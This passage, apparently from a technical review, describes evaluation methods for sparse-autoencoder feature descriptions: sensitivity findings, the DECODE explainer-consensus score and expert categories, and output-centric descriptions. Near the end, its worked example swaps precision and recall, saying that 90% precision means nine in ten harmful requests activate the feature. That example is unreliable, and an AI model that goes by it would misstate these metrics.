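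Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. This seems to conflict with the finding that broad features return in the largest SAEs. The number of active features may explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues allowed more per input as size increased, and Tian and colleagues found slightly higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. But the two studies also used different kinds of model, and Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in their widest SAEs, so the apparent conflict remains unresolved.

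### Agreement between explainers

Without a correct answer to compare with, researchers sometimes ask several explainers and see whether they agree. DECODE, the system that Kim and colleagues published in November 2026, does this with descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It splits each description into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If $n_k$ explainers contributed to group $k$, and the phrases in it have total weight $w_k$, the consensus score is

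$$S = \frac{1}{3} \sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\, w_k.$$

Each explainer's phrases share a weight of 1. If all three write the same single phrase, $S = 1$. If two agree and one doesn't, $S = 1/3$.

An expert sees these groups alongside the activating texts and three description scores, then assigns the feature to one of five categories. After a modest number of labels, a classifier extends the expert's judgements to the other features. In the case study, three experts each spent about two hours on the 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-9B, labelling 138 to 168 features or pairs of features by hand. The last column gives each expert's total after the classifier had labelled the rest:

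| Category | Meaning | Features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The descriptions capture the shared pattern | 8,403 / 7,567 / 7,319 |
| Noisy Activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 / 7,369 / 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 70 / 1,187 / 820 |
| Missed Context | The descriptions omit a topic, field or tone | 731 / 243 / 590 |
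| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 / 18 / 42 |

If these figures are right, nearly half the features have no good description and a better explainer would help with fewer than one in ten, but the evidence is thin. Each expert labelled only 16 to 25 noisy features by hand. To check the labels, one of the researchers judged 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' labels had an average F1 over the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65 against these judgements, compared with only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The 233 features were harder than average, which may make the classifier look worse than it is. The label "noisy" may also be too harsh, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features best described by their effect on the output might need their own category.

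A rule that used only the automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The rule was lenient because it accepted average scores above 0.35, even though guessing earns 0.5. The experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, compared with 10% for the rule, but they also rejected more good descriptions.

Agreement between explainers is good evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Three models that each see ten questions about the meaning of songs, such as those from Quora that activate BERT's neuron 221, will probably all write "questions about songs", even if that explanation is wrong. Models trained on similar text may also prefer the same familiar concepts and overlook the same odd spelling patterns. Disagreement can also be misleading, since one model may describe the same pattern more broadly than another.

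Kim and colleagues recognise that explainers may share biases, and add the description scores as a separate check. But Llama is the evaluator for two of the three scores and also one of the explainers. Kim and colleagues argue that a model is less able to favour its own descriptions in a classification task than in an open-ended rating. Giving each explainer a different sample of texts, including near misses, would make their agreement more meaningful.

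Consensus can also influence the people checking it. One expert read the word "missing" in the consensus for a feature, searched the texts for that word and found few matches. The expert rejected the description, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed two other judgements in the same way. The two experts who looked at the activating texts first did not have this problem.

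### What a feature does to the output

Even a perfect prediction of when a feature fires doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) discusses a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the inputs and the effect on output suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

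They describe the output side in two ways. VocabProj applies the model's final step directly to the feature. If $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the feature's direction and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for every token, then

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\, \text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

lists the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a description.

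The researchers tested the descriptions on inputs and outputs separately. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the feature generates text with that feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. A judge then picks the set of text that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

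For one group of SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. On the input test, these descriptions passed about 57% of the time, and adding either kind of output information raised this to 67%. So knowing what a feature does can help an explainer work out when it fires. But both tests are lenient, because the input test requires only a difference in averages and the output test uses random features as alternatives, which is as easy as using random non-activating texts.

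The team also compared input and output descriptions for 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the output description was more general or covered a different aspect of the same feature. Since the sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, disagreement may be more common among features as a whole.

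Output descriptions can also be used to find inputs for features that seemed never to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts that activated 62% of such "dead" features in the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer, and 9% of those in another part of the network. Most of the successful prompts contained just one token after the marker that opens a text, so they don't show that the features fire in ordinary writing.

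Paulo and colleagues found that features with poor input descriptions tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. For example, the word "reputation" is enough to describe the output of their feature for words about reputation, but an input program would have to predict when such a word is likely to come next, which may require much of the language model's knowledge.

### Claims an input-side program can support

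Suppose a program describes a feature as firing on harmful requests, and tests on a large natural sample give it a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%. A researcher searching conversations from the same source can then expect about nine in ten harmful requests to activate the feature, and about four in five of the feature's firings to be on harmful requests.

A request isn't necessarily safe just because it doesn't activate the feature. Even on familiar text, one harmful request in ten doesn't activate it, and the share could be much higher for requests in another language or style. If absorption has left an exception for a topic such as poisons, the feature could miss every harmful request on that topic even though the model detects them through another feature.

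To test whether the feature makes the model refuse such requests, the researcher needs a different experiment: switching the feature off to see whether the model starts to comply, and amplifying it to see whether the model refuses harmless requests. Replacing attention heads with code comes closer to such a test than predicting their weights, because it changes what the model computes. Even a successful intervention wouldn't show that the network follows the same steps as the program.
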